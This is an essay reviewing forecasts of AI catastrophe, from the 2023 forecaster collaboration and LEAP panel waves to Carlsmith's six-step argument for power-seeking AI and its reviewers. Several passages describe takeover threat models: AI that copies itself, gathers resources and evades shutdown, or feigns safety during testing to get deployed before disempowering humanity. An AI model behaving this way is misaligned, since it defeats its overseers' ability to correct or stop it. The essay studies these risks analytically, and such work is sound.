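Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested a simpler explanation for the deadlock: many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was not enough to absorb them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a relevant follow-up in which 22 people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 on AI alone. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts,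 whom the project found through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community.

The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A takeover that left a large and prosperous human population would not count.

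The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Debate was not the only cause of the fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so neither 0.12% nor 20% represents the views of a wider profession.

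The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. This counts against Alexander's explanation that the problem was lack of effort, at least for these 22 people.

Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. Good cruxes are hard to find, for a mathematical reason. A person's present probability must equal the average of what they would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they consider each answer:

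P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe, given yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe, given no)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant whose estimate is 25% and who sees a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would cut the estimate by three quarters, to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The participant therefore sees an 80% chance that the answer will hardly change the estimate.

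One of the best cruxes was whether an independent testing group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments for such behaviour, but said a real demonstration would raise their estimates. Concerned participants would worry less if years went by without one. Either answer could therefore bring the sides closer, but for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the expected gap would shrink only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

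Most of the other leading cruxes mattered to only one side. Concerned participants' forecasts depended on how AI alignment research would go, while sceptics' forecasts depended on whether lethal new technologies would appear or AI systems would make harmful attempts to gain power. The near-term economic effects of AI, though widely discussed, were a weak crux for both groups. For each group, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible, since peers usually have reasons, but it could also prevent a whole group from changing its view if everyone waits for someone else to change first.

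The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. For the next thousand years, sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome from AI at 30% and concerned participants at 40%. Severe outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and very low human wellbeing.

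Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, which matters especially for a thirty-year estimate. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned participants' median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Only the first date falls within the thirty years ending in 2056.

These dates reflected different starting assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so predicting a sudden end to humanity would require exceptional evidence. Concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent newcomer to be bad for people too. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. Short of a catastrophe, nothing that happens by 2030 is likely to settle which starting assumption is better. Several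 sceptics nevertheless considered their own risk estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that even a 1% risk is high.

### If AI speeds up AI research

In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute on the consequences of automating AI research. It asked 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters, whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029.

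The pilot measured progress by "effective compute", which combines spending on computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

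The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants imagined that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5%. Evidence of such performance, which evaluators could observe within a few years, would thus remove most of the disagreement about acceleration.

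Experts and superforecasters disagree about what acceleration would do to the world. METR asked both groups about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent such large effects anyway.

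The study had 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two people could have changed these medians a lot. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, so the group does not represent AI researchers in general. The pattern still matches the 2023 collaboration, where the two sides agreed that very capable AI would come this century but disagreed about what would follow.

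### LEAP and the scale of AI's importance

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. The project's first working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), aims to record what panellists believe and why. Unlike the tournament, LEAP does not have panellists debate in teams for months. Its main advantage is that it surveys them repeatedly.

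The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Panellists divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7, as a technology of the decade. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these average probabilities for the levels above it:

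| Level | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts therefore gave a 35% chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture within fourteen years, and a 30% chance that it would fall short of electricity. The scale measures the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad, so AI that ended poverty and AI that ended humanity might each reach level 10. On a separate question in the same wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted that AI's overall impact on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

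Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are modest for nine months in which AI advanced quickly. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and 11% moved down by more than one. The level superforecasters most often picked as most likely rose from 7 to 8, which brought them close to the experts.

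### LEAP's dates for AGI

LEAP asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Asked to assume that this happens, the median expert gave 2050 as the year, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also said 80%, but gave 2047 as the year.

The 2050 date marks an even chance of AGI only if AGI arrives this century. Accounting for the 20% chance that it does not means multiplying each probability by 0.8, which gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two points gives about 48% by the end of 2056 and an even chance in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats the group's medians as if they were one person's answers.

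The result is almost the same as the 49% for HLMI that the 2023 ESPAI answers imply after allowing for the years that have passed without HLMI. But LEAP's AGI should be easier to achieve, since it does not have to do physical work. LEAP panellists were also predicting when a majority of the panel would recognise AGI, which could happen some time after a company first sells it.

Superforecasters no longer seem more sceptical than experts about AI capabilities. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected. The sceptical forecasts from the 2022 tournament are therefore a poor guide to what superforecasters now think about AI progress.

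### Catastrophe and benefits in the later LEAP waves

In the ninth wave (May and June 2026), panellists answered questions about the same kind of catastrophe as in the 2022 tournament. They gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also reports the experts' forecasts with no scenario assumed, and four leading language models' answers to a similar question.

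| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four language models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

If the risk after 2050 builds up evenly, the LEAP experts' estimate for the end of 2056, with no scenario assumed, would be about 2.4%. This is less than half the estimate from the tournament's AI experts, even though AI has advanced a great deal since 2022. The two groups are mostly different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The tournament had only about thirty AI experts, and its organisers had advertised for participants among people interested in existential risk. LEAP's panel is larger and includes many economists and policy researchers.

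Even if machines can match the best humans at almost everything by 2030, the median LEAP expert sees only a 5% chance of catastrophe in the following twenty years. But the experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. In their written reasons, some forecasters said that smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity, which assumes that the smaller disasters would come first.

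Forecasters can also disagree about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Under rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, and under slow progress about 30%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panellists who gave AI a high share thought it was becoming so involved in every other threat that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. For example, if AI systems advise both sides in a nuclear war, one forecaster might attribute the war to AI and another might attribute it to the generals.

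The language models' answers for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%, and their median is three times the LEAP experts'. The institute takes such forecasts seriously because a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But the models' figures for 2050 and 2100 are close to the 5% and 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave, and those expert figures may well have been in the models' training data.

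The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, gives little support to predictions of post-scarcity by mid-century. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. For developing economies, the median forecast was about 6%, close to their average growth in the 2000s. Even with rapid AI progress, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050, down from about 2.5 million in 2023. Many panellists doubted that new treatments would be the key factor in reducing deaths in the near term, because deaths remain high where people are poor and health systems are inadequate.

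## How earlier AI forecasts turned out

How much weight these estimates deserve depends partly on how well people have forecast AI before. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions made since 1950 of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, which made up 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and they showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise had improved the dates. They had good reason to expect this, because people become good at a kind of judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody had received such feedback about human-level AI. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The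 errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined case studies beginning with the 1956 Dartmouth conference and also found that experts were generally overconfident.

All fifteen failed forecasts predicted human-level AI too early, but no other kind of failure was possible by 2012 because human-level AI had not arrived. Its absence today still does not disprove a 1970 forecast that it would arrive in 2100. The old record shows that some people expected human-level AI far too soon, but it provides little evidence about whether forecasters in general do. On narrower questions about AI that have resolved since 2022, most errors have come from expecting progress to be slower than it was.

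### Test scores and the mathematical olympiad

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 38 had known answers by 2025. Three concerned AI's scores on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions at levels from secondary school to postgraduate; and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. Another was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school pupils. AI did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group of forecasters assigned to the actual results.

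| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A single low figure in this table doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was bad. Suppose each figure is the probability the forecaster gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. A well-calibrated forecaster's figures would then be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and about one in five would be 21% or lower. But all four of the superforecasters' figures are low, the highest being 20.1%. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have only a 1-in-600 chance of getting four figures that low. For the experts, whose highest figure was 43.5%, the chance is about 1 in 28. The questions were not independent, however, because one unexpected advance in language models could raise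 every score, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four.

*AI forecasting two years in*, an essay about an earlier set of commissioned forecasts for MATH and MMLU, describes a similar error, in which the first year's scores were in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts forecast 600,000 tonnes a year and the superforecasters 320,000. The actual figure was 10,000. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and were more accurate only in AI, where progress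 was fast. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports using medians in surveys, but even the median did no better than extending the trend.

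### Milestones from the researcher surveys

ESPAI respondents also estimated when specific tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do the task within a year if it chose to. A task may become feasible before anyone demonstrates it, so the last column below gives the latest possible date for feasibility.

| Task | Survey | Forecast date | What happened |
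|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | No robot could do it by then |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2016 | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did it in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2016 | 2026 | GPT-4 could do it by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students | 2016 | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 beat the best human score on the 2024 paper in 2025 |
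| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | A mathematician and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 |

These five tasks are not a random sample of those in the survey, and some of the dates are matters of judgement. For instance, the essay task also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 were programs that looked for copied text. GPT-4's top mark in the Advanced Placement exam in American history, which includes essays, is good evidence that it could meet the task's other requirements.

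The two mathematical forecasts were about 25 years too late. The laundry forecast was too early, and respondents to the 2023 survey were still predicting when machines would master a task that the 2016 respondents had expected them to have mastered already. Researchers seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would learn to handle text and proofs, and overestimated how quickly it would learn to handle cloth. This matters for post-scarcity, which depends on much physical work.

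The researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has held up reasonably well so far. In 2016 they gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it did not arrive. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 10% chance should fail to happen about nine times in ten.

### A Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel a more carefully worded question about mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven problems, one of which mathematicians had already solved. LEAP asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of these problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert answers of 10%, 20% and 60%. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more.

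On 20 November 2026, about fourteen months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the seven problems. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and it had passed several independent checkers.

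Under LEAP's rules, however, the Riemann hypothesis does not yet count as solved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. It still listed the hypothesis as unsolved after the Lean check, according to *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) on the Chinese science news site 科学网. Alpöge has released only the code and a four-page note, because the written version runs to more than 250,000 pages. If a journal published the proof this month, the two years would end in December 2028. The answer for 2027 will therefore be no, the answer for 2030 is open, and the answer for 2040 will probably be yes. The Clay Institute took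 more than seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier.

For AI to "substantially assist", five specialists would have to agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important, and probably impossible without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites an account of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. Such a proof should easily meet that standard, since few people would write 17 million lines of code by hand.

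Some panellists will score well for 2027 even though their reasoning was wrong. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave 2% for that year because of the two-year wait, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Others gave low answers because they thought, wrongly, that AI could not do creative mathematics or would first need an entirely new architecture. Panellists who gave the same low number for 2027 will get the same good score whatever their reasons, so for this question their written explanations are more revealing than their scores will be.

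The proof can also leave a forecast unresolved if the question is worded slightly differently. In November 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 38% chance that the next Millennium problem solved would be solved by AI (isinlor, 2020). Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the result to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude, so the proof does not meet the first requirement, and that date could still turn out to be right.

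Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, because solving it would take insight and not just a known amount of effort. They thought a solution was probably not imminent because the problem had been open for so long. But months of repeated work with an AI system look rather like effort. If AI can increasingly replace rare insight with a large amount of search and checking, the age of an unsolved problem will be a weaker guide to how long it will stay unsolved.

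### Task length at the end of 2026

LEAP's eighth wave included a forecast with a much shorter deadline, the end of 2026. Participants forecast the record on METR's measure of the longest software tasks, in human working time, that an AI system completes with 80% reliability. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

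The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for December. The forecasts are for the longest horizon achieved, so later models cannot lower the figure, and a further 10% improvement would take it past the experts' median. The panel had expected the record to double or so in eight months, and a single model did it in under three weeks. Progress may not continue at that pace, because it comes in jumps as new models are released, but it is hard to call the forecasts too aggressive.

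### Faster progress and the risk of catastrophe

Earlier arrival of advanced AI leaves more time for a catastrophe before the end of 2056. But forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities may have set the risk that follows arrival too low or too high, and no test score or theorem shows which.

LEAP's later answers give a rough idea of how much the correction matters. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, and at about 5% if progress is rapid. Someone who trusts the panel about everything except the speed of AI would therefore use the 5% figure. To reach 30%, they would also have to disagree with the panel about what very capable systems will do or how well people will control them.

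The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between the tournament participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so that accuracy doesn't show whose long-term estimates to trust. This is a weak test, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and three years is a short period. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

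Always predicting no change worked well in the tournament partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Extinction forecasts are especially hard to judge by track record, because a forecaster who always predicts that humanity will survive will have been right whenever anyone is alive to check.

### Should extinction probabilities guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on these probabilities. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, but object on both political and statistical grounds. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason, they say, and an expert's estimate of 10% is not a reason unless the expert can support it. They identify three ways to support such an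 estimate and think all three fail for AI extinction.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events. A car insurer can choose among several sets of past drivers, and the choice might change its estimate by perhaps 20%. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

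A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI will need by comparing it with the brain, but that comparison rests on a much shakier assumption and doesn't address loss of control.

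Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a good track record of predicting elections would not help a forecaster convince anyone that aliens are about to land. They add that exaggerating tiny risks barely affects an ordinary track record. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always gives an event's true probability, while forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need around a trillion forecasts to show a clear lead in Brier score, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

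These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events, and luck in the events they get swamps the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out. Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. G's Brier score is then worse by ε³/3 per question on average, and the variance of the difference is about ε⁴/3. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the number of questions is roughly

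1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² = 8.1/ε² ≈ 81,000

Only one question in a hundred separates F from G, so organisers who asked only about events that F puts below 1% would need about 800 questions. A forecaster who grossly exaggerates probabilities would be easier to catch. If someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, and those estimates are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none will happen.

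Language models that now match superforecasters could answer 800 questions about improbable events, which few people would do, so exaggeration of small risks is easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their point about elections and aliens holds, though, because a forecaster with an excellent record on earthquakes and plane crashes might still have no idea about superintelligence.

### Are the estimates too high?

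Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to report the upper end of their range.

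They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. That rule is defensible in a political argument but poor for estimating risk, since evidence of error in either direction should count, and forecasters have mostly underestimated AI capabilities.

If governments had to use someone's numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor would have preferred the superforecasters', because earlier research had found superforecasters more accurate than experts. On the tournament questions that have since been resolved, the two groups were almost equally accurate overall, and the experts were more accurate about AI.

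Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasts of AI milestones useful if the question is clear, and Narayanan co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. But they warn that a clear question can still be about the wrong thing. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it had little bearing on policy, because passing exams does not even show that AI can replace workers.

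### Acting without a reliable number

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) argues that Kapoor misunderstands Bayesian reasoning, which works with subjective probabilities. This does not answer the main complaint, because someone can hold a coherent degree of belief and still be unable to justify it to a sceptical voter.

A more practical reply is that governments cannot avoid the question by refusing to give a number. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 billion and would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe, *p*, by a tenth. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill 800 million people and that the government values each life at $1 million, so the loss would be $800 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if

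0.1 × *p* × $800 trillion > $50 billion

which means that *p* must be above about 0.06%. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower than that, whether or not any official has written the figure down.

People who disagree widely about the risk can still agree on this measure. Even the tournament's superforecasters, whose median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.73%, were far above the 0.06% threshold, so they should support it along with the more worried experts. But if the measure cost $5 trillion, as a long halt in AI development might, the threshold would be about 6%. That is just above the median estimate of the tournament's AI experts and below the estimates of many individual experts. The decision would then require more precision than anyone can justify, which makes Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism persuasive here.

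Their own recommendation has the same problem. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader commented below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. The reader also asked why policies should not have to work if the risk is high as well.

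Another reader pointed out that to use these numbers, as in the calculation above, the government also has to know how much a policy would reduce the risk. For asteroids, scientists can estimate the danger if nobody acts and then estimate how much a deflection mission would change it. AI has no such clear baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. The assumption that a measure would cut the risk by a tenth may therefore be as much of a guess as the estimate of the risk.

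## Arguments that multiply the steps to catastrophe

Forecasters can give reasons for a probability by dividing the route to catastrophe into steps, estimating the chance of each step and multiplying these chances together. A reader who disagrees can then say which step is wrong and work out how much it matters, which is impossible with a single figure such as 10%. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 humanity will have permanently lost power to AI systems that sought it against their makers' intentions.

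### Six steps to about 5%

The argument concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over people.

Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

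P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
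| Damaging failures: some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the 65% for feasibility on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He gave incentives 80% because many valuable tasks seem to require planning and an understanding of the wider world. He left the other 20% for a future in which collections of specialised tools do the work instead.

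A safe system may be hard to build, but that leads to trouble only if a flawed one is much easier to build and still looks worth using. Carlsmith expected developers to struggle to control a system's objectives, because machine learning selects for measured behaviour without revealing the goals behind it. But he also thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary tests would reveal many problems. A system could pass those tests by pretending to be safe, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody detected the pretence.

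If the first three steps hold, somebody will probably deploy a flawed system, because developers vary in caution and competition pushes the careful ones to keep up. The $1 trillion damage threshold is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The estimate leaves a 35% chance of avoiding such damage, mainly because smaller accidents would serve as warnings and companies have strong incentives to avoid mistakes on that scale.

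A trillion dollars of damage is far from the loss of all human power. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after several nuclear accidents, and a large AI disaster might likewise lead governments to ban some systems worldwide. But governments could fail to respond in time if AI were improving very quickly, or if flawed systems behaved well until detection posed little risk to them. Carlsmith put the step from such damage to disempowerment at 40%. He put the final step, from disempowerment to catastrophe, at 95% rather than 100% because a future run by AI systems could conceivably be a good one.

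He described the result as "highly-unstable". His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Low values for the individual steps gave a total of about 1%, and high values gave about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps. Faster AI progress alone can't explain the increase, because raising feasibility to 100% and leaving the other steps unchanged gives only 7.9%. He must have become more pessimistic about at least one later step.

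The deadline of 2070 is fourteen years after the end of 2056, so on his 2021 assumptions the probability by the end of 2056 is at most the original 5%. The estimate of "more than 10%" gives no upper limit.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outside researchers to review the draft, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their estimates. Twelve reviewers gave an overall probability, and the median was about 3%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, 0.00002%, or about one in five million. Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the highest, more than 77%.

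Five of the reviews show where the differences arise. These reviews are by Thorstad, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, Leopold Aschenbrenner (who later worked at OpenAI), and the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo.

| | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damaging failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
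| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

The largest disagreements concern alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If Carlsmith had used Garfinkel's figures for those two steps and kept his own for the other four, the result would have been

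0.65 × 0.80 × **0.15** × 0.65 × **0.30** × 0.95 ≈ 1.4%

With Kokotajlo's figures for the same two steps, it would have been

0.65 × 0.80 × **0.75** × 0.65 × **0.95** × 0.95 ≈ 23%

Two changes thus produce a sixteenfold difference, although nobody has changed their mind about when AI will arrive or whether companies will want it.

Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He did not trust the multiplication, and neither did Soares.

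### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, in an article that described six stages at which the campaign might fail. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gives a 1.6% chance of surviving all six. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses the forecast as an example of how a list of stages can make almost any outcome look improbable.

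Part of the problem is that people forget to update their estimates for later stages to assume that the earlier ones have happened. According to a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Silver was probably imagining Trump as he seemed in 2015 when he estimated the later stages. He should have imagined a candidate who had already won the early stages and was therefore stronger than Silver had thought.

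The same mistake can badly distort an estimate of AI risk. Suppose there is an even chance that methods for overseeing AI work badly. If they do, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if they work well, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

because once the first step has happened, oversight is probably working badly and the other steps are likely to follow.

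People are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that by late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which required roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then being nominated at the convention. Both would have sounded overconfident to many people. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can't give a six-step outcome more than 26%, or a twelve-step outcome more than 7%, whatever the evidence.

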